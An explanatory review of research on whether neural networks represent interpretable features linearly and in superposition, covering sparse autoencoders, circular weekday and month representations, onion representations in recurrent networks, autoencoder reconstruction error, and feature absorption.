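# Are neural networks made of interpretable features? The evidence on linear representation and superposition

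## What does it mean to say that a network is made of features?

Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain, in terms people can understand, how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A network such as a language model consists of layers of simple arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them step by step to improve the outputs, and it produces no description of what each part does. Researchers therefore need a unit of analysis, similar to a variable in an ordinary computer program. Their main candidate is the feature, a property of the input that the network itself represents and uses. For example, the property of being written in Arabic might be a feature.

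Many interpretability researchers assume that a network's internal state is a sum of features, each stored as a direction. The assumption matters most for ambitious interpretability, which aims to explain all of a network's computation rather than selected parts. If the assumption is false, or true only of some features, researchers will have to find a different unit of explanation or give up that aim.

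### Activations, neurons and directions

While a language model processes text, each layer holds a list of numbers, called the activation, for each token (a word or part of a word). A list of d numbers is also a point in a space with d dimensions, and in large language models d runs to thousands. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers. The dot product measures how far an activation extends along a direction by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results.

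In the simplest case, each number, or neuron, would stand for one property. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron responds only to red, another only to left-facing curves, and another only to dog snouts. Some real neurons come close, such as the curve detectors in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

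For some activations, there is no reason to expect individual neurons to be interpretable. Suppose we multiply a model's word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent individual words) by an invertible matrix, and multiply the weights that follow by the inverse. The outputs stay the same, but each number in the embeddings now means something different. The same is true in transformers, the standard design for language models, of the residual stream, which is the running total to which each layer adds its output. Its coordinates are no more special than any other directions.

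So researchers turned from neurons to directions. Word embeddings had already provided a well-known example. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if there were a direction for gender. Chris Olah, later of Anthropic, and colleagues generalized the idea in *Zoom In* (2020). They proposed, as one of three "speculative claims", that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons.

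### The linear representation hypothesis

The proposal now goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, separate it into two claims. One is that every feature is one-dimensional: it lies along a single line, so that one number, its strength, gives its whole state. The other is that an activation is a sparse sum of features. In symbols,

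x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ = Σ aᵢfᵢ

where x is the activation, fᵢ is the direction of feature i, and aᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current input. "Sparse" means that nearly all the strengths are zero at any one time. A French sentence about a bridge would involve a feature for French and one for bridges, and leave those for chess and DNA at zero.

The formula requires only the last step, from strengths to activation, to be linear. The strength aᵢ can depend on the input in a very complicated way. Recognising sarcasm, for example, may take many layers. Elhage and colleagues argue that networks have a reason to store features linearly. Each layer begins with a linear function, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature immediately, whereas a feature stored in another format would take several layers to extract. Since this argument is about efficiency,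 some features could still be stored in other formats.

Whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature" and used the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they conceded that this is slightly circular. They also noted that one can redescribe apparently non-linear representations as linear ones with more exotic features. If the linear representation hypothesis allowed any such redescription, it would be very hard to refute, so researchers have to specify what can count as a feature before they test it.

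Olah has since narrowed the claim. In a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), written in response to Engels and colleagues, he acknowledged that the 2022 definition had conflated one-dimensionality with linearity in the mathematical sense. He now uses "linear" to mean that the vectors of features that occur together add, and that a feature's vector grows longer without changing direction as the feature becomes more intense. Neither property limits a feature to one dimension. If some features have more, such as a circle that holds the days of the week, Olah thinks most interpretability work can adapt with little change. If the vectors do not add and scale, he wrote, "it's back to the drawing board", because even basic questions such as how to think about weights would reopen. He added that he was not at all confident the definition would last.

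### Superposition

A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. A language model appears to handle far more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues note, for example, that such models have information about people with only modest public presences. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. This causes interference, because each active feature also slightly affects the readouts of others.

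The smallest instructive case has three features in two dimensions, with directions of length 1 set 120° apart. The dot product of any direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. We can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and replacing any negative result with zero. This last step, called a ReLU, is a standard component of neural networks.

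| Active features (strength 1) | Readouts for features 1, 2, 3 | After the threshold at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the readout recovers it perfectly. When two are active, it recovers the right pair, but at half strength. When all three are active, their vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were active. Raising all three strengths by the same amount never changes the activation, so this common level is the only information the scheme loses.

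Superposition works well only when features are sparse, because the amount of interference depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three features is active on one input in twenty, independently of the others, then about 95 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have just one, and fewer than one in a thousand have all three. If each is active half the time, all three are active and cancel completely on one such input in seven.

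Training can find such arrangements on its own. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it, with a ReLU on the output. Each feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. When features were never zero, a network with two dimensions and five features of unequal importance gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When features were zero 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs pointing opposite ways. At 90 per cent it kept all five, in a pentagon. Versions without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions, at any level of sparsity. The table shows why the ReLU matters. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative interference without changing the active feature.

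A further experiment tested whether a network could compute with features as well as store them, by having it calculate the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. The obvious method needs two neurons per feature, so it could handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the network handled more features than it had neurons, and its neurons became polysemantic, much like those in real language models.

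Both results come from very small networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. The experimenters also made the data out of sparse, separate features, so the networks' behaviour is good evidence about what training does with such features, but no evidence that text or images consist of them.

Mathematics can at least settle how much room there is. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider a layer that stores m features linearly, with at most k active at once, and ask how many dimensions it needs if a linear readout must recover every strength to within a small error ε. About k² log m dimensions suffice. The construction is short:

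- Choose m directions at random. Once d reaches roughly (log m)/μ², every pair of them very probably overlaps by less than μ.
- Each active feature disturbs the readout of another by less than μ, so k active features disturb it by less than kμ.
- Set μ = ε/k. The total disturbance stays below ε, and the number of dimensions comes to about k² log m, divided by ε².

Going from a million features to a trillion therefore only doubles the number of dimensions required, while doubling the number of features active at once quadruples it. The paper also proves that no other arrangement does much better. Any scheme with linear readout needs on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k) dimensions, and adding a threshold to the readout does not change the rate of growth. Non-linear decoding needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions, by a classical result in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse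 signals from few measurements. A network that stores features linearly might therefore also hold some that no linear readout can recover.

These theorems show that a few thousand dimensions could hold the concepts a language model evidently uses, which removes one objection to the scheme. Garg and colleagues did not examine trained networks, and whether training produces such an arrangement is a separate, empirical question.

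### Sparse autoencoders

If the hypothesis holds, finding a network's features means working out, from many activations, the directions fᵢ and the few strengths that are not zero for each activation. Researchers usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network. They run the model under study on a large body of text, record the activations at one layer, and train the SAE to reconstruct them while keeping the model's own weights fixed.

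An SAE has two halves. The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix E and applies a ReLU, which gives a list z = ReLU(Ex). Each entry of z belongs to one latent, as researchers call the entries of the SAE's dictionary, and there are usually many more latents than dimensions in x. The decoder multiplies z by a second matrix D. Column i of D is the direction that latent i contributes, so the reconstruction Dz is a weighted sum of directions. In the form that Engels and colleagues give, training minimises

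‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₀

averaged over the recorded activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second counts the active latents, a number known as L0, and the constant λ sets how much reconstruction error one fewer active latent is worth. Because a count gives training no slope to follow, practitioners replace it with a smoother penalty.

The reconstruction Dz has the same form as Σ aᵢfᵢ, so the SAE is a natural tool for applying the hypothesis. It is a poor test of the hypothesis, however, because it returns a list of directions and strengths for any activations, including ones that the network built in some other way. The loss does not reward a latent for matching a unit that the network uses, or for having a meaning, so calling a latent a feature requires separate evidence. It is also unclear whether a latent's encoder vector or its decoder vector would be the feature's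 "true" direction. Garg and colleagues prove that the vector that stores a feature and the vector that reads it out can be almost perpendicular, so a mismatch between the encoder and decoder vectors is consistent with the hypothesis.

The early results were still encouraging. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable latents from a one-layer transformer. By mid-2024 Anthropic had trained an SAE with 13 million latents on its language model Claude, and some corresponded to individual neighbourhoods of San Francisco. Olah wrote in Anthropic's July 2024 notes that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important open problem, and that progress since then had been very significant.

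In the same notes, Olah noted that Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city, for which the SAE had no latents. He assumed there were at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood and inferred that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found. The inference assumes that a model stores each piece of knowledge as a separate feature.

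### Some features or all of them

Lewis Smith (2024) disputes that assumption in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay distinguishes a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Smith considers the weak form well supported but the strong form much more speculative, because finding many linear features reveals little about how the rest of the network works. Researchers find these features with methods that look for linear features, so their successes could be a biased sample.

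The strong form could be true even if many of the directions meant nothing to a human reader. Smith gives the example of a loop counter in a program, which has a definite function in the computation but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. A complete description in human terms also requires what Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption, that each direction stands for something a person can interpret in isolation. If both the strong form and this assumption hold, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole model.

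Anthropic's founding case for the research programme relies on a catalogue of that kind. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) presents the work on superposition as the foundation for the field's longer-term aims. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues argue that being able to list all of a model's features would greatly help researchers be confident that it will never deliberately deceive anyone, because they could then make statements about every unit of the computation and show that certain mechanisms are absent. Such statements need what the paper calls a universal quantifier, meaning they must cover everything, so the weak form cannot support them.

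Smith doubts that a catalogue of features could cover everything a network has learned. The argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations, such as a rule written down somewhere in a system, from tacit ones, which exist only in how the system is disposed to behave. A network might move chess knights correctly because many circuits and rules of thumb jointly produce legal moves, without any direction that represents the rule, so even a longer catalogue would not include it. This hypothetical example does not show that language models work this way, but it illustrates how the strong form could be false even if SAEs keep finding thousands of sensible latents.

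Smith thinks the weaker versions of these hypotheses are probably true and the strong versions probably false, and that SAEs can be useful either way. But a safety argument that depends on listing every feature could fail if the strong versions are false, because harmful behaviour could arise in a part of the computation that the list leaves out.

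## Is each feature a single direction?

The linear representation hypothesis claims that each feature lies along a single line and that features combine by addition. Researchers have challenged both claims. The evidence for features with more than one dimension comes from large language models, while the clearest evidence for features that are not linear at all comes from small networks trained on an artificial task.

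### Circles for days and months

Any two directions span a plane, so Engels and colleagues define two-dimensional features in a way that excludes mere pairs of ordinary features. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates separates it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, the latitude and longitude of places might be independent, and features for different dog breeds might never occur together. Any other feature is irreducible. Points spread around a circle of radius 1 form an irreducible feature. If the horizontal coordinate is 0.6, the vertical one must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the two are not independent, and rotating the axes does not change that.

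Because real activations are noisy, the researchers turned the definition into two graded measures. The first is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other across all rotations. The second is the largest share of the points that fits into a thin band. A high share suggests that something simpler than a two-dimensional feature accounts for the points.

The researchers used SAEs to find candidate multi-dimensional features. SAE training penalizes each active latent, so an SAE tends to cover a two-dimensional feature with many latents that point in similar directions, rather than combine two latents. The researchers grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder vectors, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along the principal components, the directions in which the points vary most. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, a small language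 model from 2019, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in calendar order. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had circles for days and months. Few other groups were interpretable, and the researchers do not know whether interpretable multi-dimensional features are rare or their method missed them.

A circle in a plot may play no part in the model's computation. GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do calendar arithmetic. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", it got 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions right, about as many as guessing would. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143, so the researchers ran their interventions on these two models.

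They fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to a circle. Then they moved the activation to the position of a different day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the model's scores towards the answer for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. The plane they had found through the SAE also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, using it put the new answer's score above the old one's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the activations.

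The first version of the paper had the title *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. The later title says "One-Dimensionally Linear", because a circle lies in a flat plane. A day at angle θ contributes

cos θ · u + sin θ · v

to the activation, where u and v are two fixed, perpendicular directions, and this contribution adds to those of other features in the usual way. The circle is therefore evidence against one-dimensionality and leaves additivity untouched. In the revised hypothesis that Engels and colleagues propose, an activation is still a sparse sum, but each term can be a point in a small subspace, and different subspaces are nearly perpendicular.

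The circles also fit Olah's requirement that a feature's vector keep its direction as the feature grows more intense. The strongest principal component in the plots was an intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone than a circle.

### A ring or seven points

One could still describe the weekday circle as seven one-dimensional features that happen to share a plane. Olah suggested in Anthropic's July 2024 notes that continuity would favour the multi-dimensional description. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, for example, points between the days would also represent times. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in a late layer of Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" was shifted slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

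Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed, the model's behaviour changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. Time of day shifted the activation around the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Of the variation due to clock time, 99.8 per cent lay outside the weekday plane. Moving the activation around the circle barely changed the model's predicted hour for a train's departure, whereas moving it in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one or two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters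 with little between them.

The earlier interventions don't show whether the days form a continuous ring or seven separate points. Most of them moved an activation from one day's position to another's. In a sweep across the whole plane, Engels and colleagues recorded only which answer scored highest, and either arrangement would divide the plane into sectors. Their finding that the model calculates with this plane stands, but the most famous example of a multi-dimensional feature may be seven directions in a meaningful order. Continuity is also unusually hard to test with days of the week because, unlike temperatures or colours, they have few natural in-between values.

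### Position stored as scale

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a more serious problem, a representation that does not add and scale. They studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running state. They trained the networks to repeat up to nine random tokens, so the state at the end of the input had to hold the whole sequence.

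A linear solution would give each position in the sequence its own set of directions. The smallest networks instead used the same direction for a token wherever it appeared, and marked its position by scale. In a simplified version, the sequence C, A, B becomes

1·c + 0.1·a + 0.01·b

where c, a and b are the vectors for the three tokens. The network outputs the dominant token, C, and receives it back as its next input. It can then remove C's vector from the state, which leaves A dominant. The researchers call these onion representations, because each layer has to come off before the next is readable. The state is still a sum of vectors, but a shorter vector means a later position instead of a weaker feature, so the representation violates Olah's requirement about scaling. No subspace belongs to any one position.

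To test these explanations, Csordás and colleagues edited the state in ways that should change particular tokens, and counted how often the network then output the intended sequence. The columns give the number of entries in the network's state:

| What the edit assumes | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
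| Separate directions for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| A separate scale for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Edits by scale work in networks of every size, including those that clearly use linear subspaces, so their success alone does not prove that a network uses an onion representation. The stronger evidence is that both kinds of linear edit fail in the two smallest networks, even though these networks repeat at least 95 per cent of sequences correctly. The search for linear directions succeeded in equally small networks that did not receive their own outputs as input, so small size alone does not explain the failure.

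The result refutes the claim that neural networks always store features linearly. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because the larger networks found linear solutions and an onion's contents can only be read in order, which suits repetition but few other tasks. Csordás and colleagues did not test any language models, but they suspect that such models could face similar pressure because they must fit an enormous number of features into a limited space.

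### How a sparse autoencoder covers a curve

If some features are curved, an SAE has to approximate them with straight lines. Suppose that a network stores hue as a point on a circle of radius 1, and that an SAE has n latents whose directions are evenly spaced around the circle. Strengths cannot be negative. If only one latent is active, the best reconstruction of a hue at an angle φ from that latent has strength cos φ and leaves a squared error of sin² φ. The worst case is a hue halfway between two latents, where the error is

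sin²(π/n)

or about 19 per cent of the activation's squared length for 7 latents and 1.3 per cent for 28.

Activating two neighbouring latents would remove the error entirely, but the SAE's loss adds a penalty of λ for each active latent. For the worst hue, activating the second latent lowers the total loss only if λ is below 0.19 with 7 latents, or below 0.013 with 28. With a larger dictionary, the loss therefore favours a separate latent for each narrow range of hues. A researcher reading the 28-latent dictionary would find 28 separate colour features, although the network represents hue as one circle. A block of two perpendicular directions, with strengths that can be negative, reconstructs every hue exactly.

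Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, generalise this example. They model an activation as an additive mixture of manifolds,

x = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ

where each mᵢ is a point on one of a large number of curves or surfaces, only a few of which contribute at a time. If every manifold is a ray from zero, this reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. They offer the model as a setting in which they can define terms exactly, and do not claim that networks must obey it. Within it, an SAE can represent a manifold in three ways:

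- **Compact capture:** one small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point.
- **Shattering:** each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold, and latents for different stretches are rarely active together.
- **Dilution:** many latents with overlapping stretches are active at once, and no small group accounts for the whole.

Bhalla and colleagues tested which of these happens in practice by training SAEs of five designs on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where activations for concepts such as temperature, colour and year form smooth curves or surfaces. They reconstructed each manifold from a growing number of latents. The reconstructions kept improving well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions the manifold occupied, which indicates dilution. On the manifold for years, typical latents responded to the year's final digit, and so became active once a decade, while others responded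 to the decade itself.

Dilution makes individual latents hard to interpret. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay by Goodfire, the interpretability company that led this work, describes a curve on which a language model arranges words by how closely they rhyme with "-ore". The automated labels for the latents that make up the curve include words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation" and the geometry of triangles, but none of the labels is about rhyme.

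The study also suggests one possible reason why the search by Engels and colleagues found so little. In a test on three known manifolds, the similarity of decoder vectors did not show which latents belonged together. Statistics on whether latents tend to be active together or separately worked much better. A search using these statistics also found an unexpected manifold for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call the approach a workaround, because many latents respond to several things, which blurs the groups.

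### Dictionaries of blocks

Another approach is to build the larger units into the dictionary. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace the latents of an SAE with blocks of a few directions each. Their block-sparse featurizer computes a vector of strengths for each block, keeps the blocks with the longest vectors, and sets the others to zero. The strengths in an active block can take any value, positive or negative. The penalty therefore depends on how many concepts are present, not on where each one lies on its manifold.

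One test used artificial data made by adding together points from known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. Single blocks recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of the variance of each shape's contribution, depending on the design, compared with about 53 per cent for a standard SAE and a best possible score of 99 per cent. The data were generated from the additive model that the method assumes, so the result shows that the method works when that assumption holds, but not whether it holds in real networks.

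All the tests on real networks used vision models. On DINOv3, an image model, Fel and colleagues found that blocks of two to four directions described the activations in fewer bits than single directions did. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average. In InceptionV1, one block covered the whole range of curve orientations that researchers had previously assigned to separate curve-detector neurons. Fel and colleagues say that when an SAE splits this manifold among many latents, the split is an artefact of the SAE. But the curve-detector neurons also split the orientations, and this cannot be an SAE artefact because the neurons are part of the network.

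Blocks do not fully remove the problem. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, built an artificial data set of 64 lines and 64 curved manifolds and gave the method favourable settings. Blocks recovered 77 per cent of the variance on average, against 36 per cent for single SAE latents and 65 per cent for latents grouped afterwards. Some manifolds still split between two blocks, even when no features were correlated and even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. The two blocks were usually nearly perpendicular, and each held part of the shape. Every manifold fitted into a single block in at least one of ten training runs, so their shapes do not make splitting unavoidable.

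Jerpelea and Ananthram cannot fully explain why it happens. They reduced it with a selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete, which raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 per cent. Block size also caused problems. A three-dimensional block sometimes absorbed up to three unrelated linear features, and attempts to train blocks of different sizes together failed. In real image models, most features were spread over several blocks.

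### Does the sum of features survive?

Goodfire's researchers take all this as a reason to redefine features while continuing to break networks into interpretable parts. The company develops and promotes methods for doing this, so it has an interest in this reading. It describes the evidence for curved structure as "abundant and undeniable", and argues that researchers need tools that follow the curves. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* adds that straight lines are not the universal "atoms" of neural networks, but that SAEs remain useful to anyone who keeps their limits in mind. On this view, an activation is still a sparse sum of meaningful parts, and a complete catalogue of them is still possible, though it would include shapes as well as directions.

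Another reading, less favorable to the superposition hypothesis, is that it doesn't explain this geometry. Under that hypothesis, features overlap because there are too few dimensions. If that were the only reason, it would not matter which features overlapped with which, and almost any nearly perpendicular arrangement would do. It clearly does matter for weekdays, because their features are arranged in order.

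Suppose someone had a complete list of a layer's features, with a description of each and its strength on every input, but not the directions. They could build a substitute layer by choosing directions at random. It would have all the features, but not the calendar order that Mistral uses for its arithmetic. Adding the original directions to the list would restore that order, but only as a large table of numbers that nobody understands.

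Treating the weekday circle as one block solves the problem for weekdays but does not explain why features with related meanings tend to point in similar directions throughout the space. The directions SAEs find may even be by-products of some other scheme. For example, if a network arranged sentences so that the distance between two of them matched the difference in their meaning, sentences about boats would form a cluster, and so would sentences about blue things. An SAE might then find a "boat" latent and a "blue" latent, even though the network was using the distances.

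In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) agree that the standard account of superposition does not explain ordered circles or clusters, but they extend that account to cover them. Earlier toy models mostly used features that occur independently, so any overlap between their directions was harmful. Prieto and colleagues trained a small autoencoder to compress records of which of 10,000 words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. Words that occurred together received similar directions, so each helped to reconstruct the other. For example, "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". In 81 per cent of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better with the surrounding words than without them.

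The months formed a circle in this network too, because January appears in passages with February and December more often than with August. The true features here are known to be twelve separate words, each present or absent, so a circle can arise without any two-dimensional feature. This fits the seven separate weekday states that Gupta and colleagues found.

Other shapes have a different origin. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another, using data in which every pair of cities occurred equally often. The network stored each city's coordinates along two directions, which together formed a map. When the researchers kept only those two directions, accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent. When they removed only those two, it fell to 22 per cent. They call features that hold a quantity value-coding, and features that record whether something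 is there presence-coding.

This suggests telling the cases apart by checking whether a shape follows from which features occur together, or exists without any such correlation because the network needs the quantities for a calculation. The shapes for weekdays and months in a language model could have both causes, since neighbouring months appear in similar contexts and the model also does arithmetic with them. Prieto and colleagues leave separating the two causes in realistic models to future work.

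## Do the features account for everything, and is there only one way to list them?

Even if activations are sums of features, some of them lines and some curves, a list of those features could fail to explain the network. It might leave out parts that affect the output, or many different lists might fit the activations equally well. SAEs have both problems. They never reconstruct activations completely, and their latents change with the size of the dictionary and even with the random initialization. It is hard to tell whether these problems come from the network or from the SAE.

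### What SAEs leave out

Researchers call the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct dark matter. If it consisted only of features for which the SAE had no room, larger SAEs would eventually remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found signs that they would not. On layer 20 of Google's model Gemma 2 9B, the share of variance that an SAE with n latents leaves unexplained roughly follows the curve

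0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317)

which gives 31 per cent for 16,000 latents and 22 per cent for a million. On this curve, no SAE would get below 18.6 per cent. That floor is an extrapolation, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, and nobody has proved that the error is irreducible.

To find out what the error consists of, Engels and colleagues tried to predict it from the activation with a linear map. They used published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted the maps on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. According to the paper's summary, the maps predicted about half of the error vector and over 90 per cent of its size. In the detailed results, they predicted 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error vector, averaged over its coordinates, and 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in its squared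 length, depending on the SAE. The tokens that a small SAE reconstructed badly were mostly the ones that larger SAEs also reconstructed badly.

The linear map B splits the error into two parts:

x − SAE(x) = Bx + r

Engels and colleagues call Bx the linear error and the remainder, r, the nonlinear error. In the middle layers they studied, r stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew wider at a fixed L0, so nearly all the improvement came from a smaller linear error. In other layers, r fell somewhat.

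The linear and nonlinear parts of the error also behave differently. The researchers chose an SAE for which the two parts were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 54 per cent for the linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These differences are modest, but they suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features. Both parts still harmed the model's next-token predictions, each roughly in proportion to its size.

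"Nonlinear error" is error that a linear function of the activation cannot predict. The term does not imply that the network has non-linear features. An SAE applies a threshold, which makes it a non-linear function of the activation, so its own mistakes could produce nonlinear error even if every feature were a direction. Engels and colleagues suspect that such mistakes make up most of r. They tested this on SAE outputs, which are sums of known directions, by adding noise to imitate the SAE's mistakes. The amount of noise had a correlation of 0.90 with the amount their method attributed to such mistakes, but the method did not work on sums of random vectors. A better procedure for choosing which latents to activate left r almost unchanged, so if the SAE is the source of r, the problem probably lies more in its dictionary than in its encoder.

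The same paper reports a result in favour of linearity. In the real models, a linear function of the activation predicted its squared length almost perfectly. This would be expected if the features were perpendicular directions fᵢ of length 1, each either off or on at a fixed strength sᵢ. The squared length of an activation would then be the sum of sᵢ² over the active features, and the dot product of the activation with the fixed vector Σ sᵢfᵢ would give the same sum. If activations were instead a bell-shaped cloud centred on zero, no linear function could predict the squared length at all. The test is not very strict, because any cloud of points that lies far from zero compared with its own width would also pass.

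How much the missing part matters depends on what you want to explain. Shi and colleagues report that when Anthropic traced computations through an 18-layer model, 39 per cent of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, ran through error terms instead of interpretable units. Anthropic's researchers judged that their method gave a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neither figure is a percentage of activation variance, so neither measures the same gap as the curve above.

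### Larger dictionaries and curved features

Curved features could explain why larger SAEs bring diminishing returns. An SAE may keep adding latents to a common curve at the expense of rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turned this into a model. They rank features by frequency and assume that the frequency of feature i is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that spending n latents on a feature reduces its loss to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, curves repay extra latents for so long that an SAE with N latents discovers a number of features proportional only to

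N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, 10,000 times as many latents would find only 1,000 times as many features. In one simulation, where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

Nobody knows whether real SAEs are in this position, because nobody has measured α or β for the features of a language model. Encouragingly, Michaud and colleagues also found that SAEs soon stopped gaining from extra latents when points on an artificial manifold varied in intensity as well as position. The calendar circles vary in intensity too, so they may use up fewer latents than a perfect circle would.

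Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for the effect of geometry in real models by measuring 844 published SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Wider dictionaries reduced error much more in some layers than in others. They also estimated how sharply the cloud of activations in each layer curves. In the 9B model, curvature alone accounted for 93 per cent of the differences between layers in how fast error fell with width. Curvature and the number of dimensions together were also better than depth in the network at predicting this rate for blocks of layers left out of the fit.

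Because these properties go together in real networks, the researchers also trained SAEs on 150 artificial shapes, where they could vary each property separately. The number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly error fell, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest size. SAEs reconstructed completely flat shapes almost perfectly.

The results on artificial shapes are good evidence that curvature can cause lasting error. The evidence from Gemma is harder to interpret, because the estimates describe the whole cloud of activations rather than individual features. Sparse sums of straight directions form many flat pieces that meet at angles, and a measure of curvature might also count those angles as curvature. Zaher and colleagues say they would need richer data to show that the error persists with a dictionary of unlimited size.

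### Splitting and absorption

Even the part of the activation that SAEs explain can be divided into features in more than one way. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one latent in a smaller one. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded text. The narrower latents may correspond to real distinctions that the smaller SAE had no room for, but the larger SAE may also be dividing a curve into pieces or just lowering its loss. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues in which the data had only two true features, each a cluster of points. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of sparsity penalties. Splitting is therefore not proof that the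 original latent combined several real features.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, discovered a more troublesome variant. Let p be a network's direction for "starts with S", and let c be its direction for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, its activation contains p + c. An SAE can cover this in two ways:

| Latents in the dictionary | Active on "short" | Penalty | Reconstruction |
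|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | both | 2λ | perfect |
| p and p + c | only p + c | λ | perfect |

The second dictionary uses fewer active latents, so training favours it, but its "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. They reproduced it with four artificial features in perpendicular directions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one.

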